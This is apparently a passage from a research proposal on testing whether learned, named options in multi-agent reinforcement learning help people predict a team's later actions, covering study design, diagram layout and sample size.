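2. For new runs, the researchers record which option was running, which agents took part and whether the team achieved what the name suggests.
3. Other people see the first part of a run with one of four explanations: the named options, the same options with their names shuffled, the apples collected so far and by whom, or a list of each agent's moves.
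4. They predict something about the rest of the run, such as which apple the team will collect next or which agent will walk farthest. The researchers score the answers against the recording.

If people predict better with named options than with moves, larger units help. If they also predict better than with the list of apples, the learned options add something beyond the tasks that designers already named.

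The explanation must stop before the moment people are asked about, or they could read the answer from it, as they could from the 2022 charts. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes the drawback that explanations in such tests can't include what people have to predict, even where it would be useful in practice.

The diagrams would need a separate box for each use of an option, because a team may use an option several times and the current method gives each task only one box. Under that method, the sequence "gather, form a row, gather" would produce arrows in both directions between the two boxes. If every option required all four agents, the boxes would form a simple list. A partial order would become useful only when sub-groups run different options at the same time, like the pairs at the switch and the box.

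As in the studies by Boggess and colleagues, each person could try several explanations in random order. Each explanation should come with a different team, so that people can't reuse option names they already learned. Comparing two explanations would require about 36 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if named options improved predictions half as much as the 2026 summaries improved answers, relative to how much people vary. Participants should rate the explanations before they learn their scores, so that the scores don't affect the ratings.
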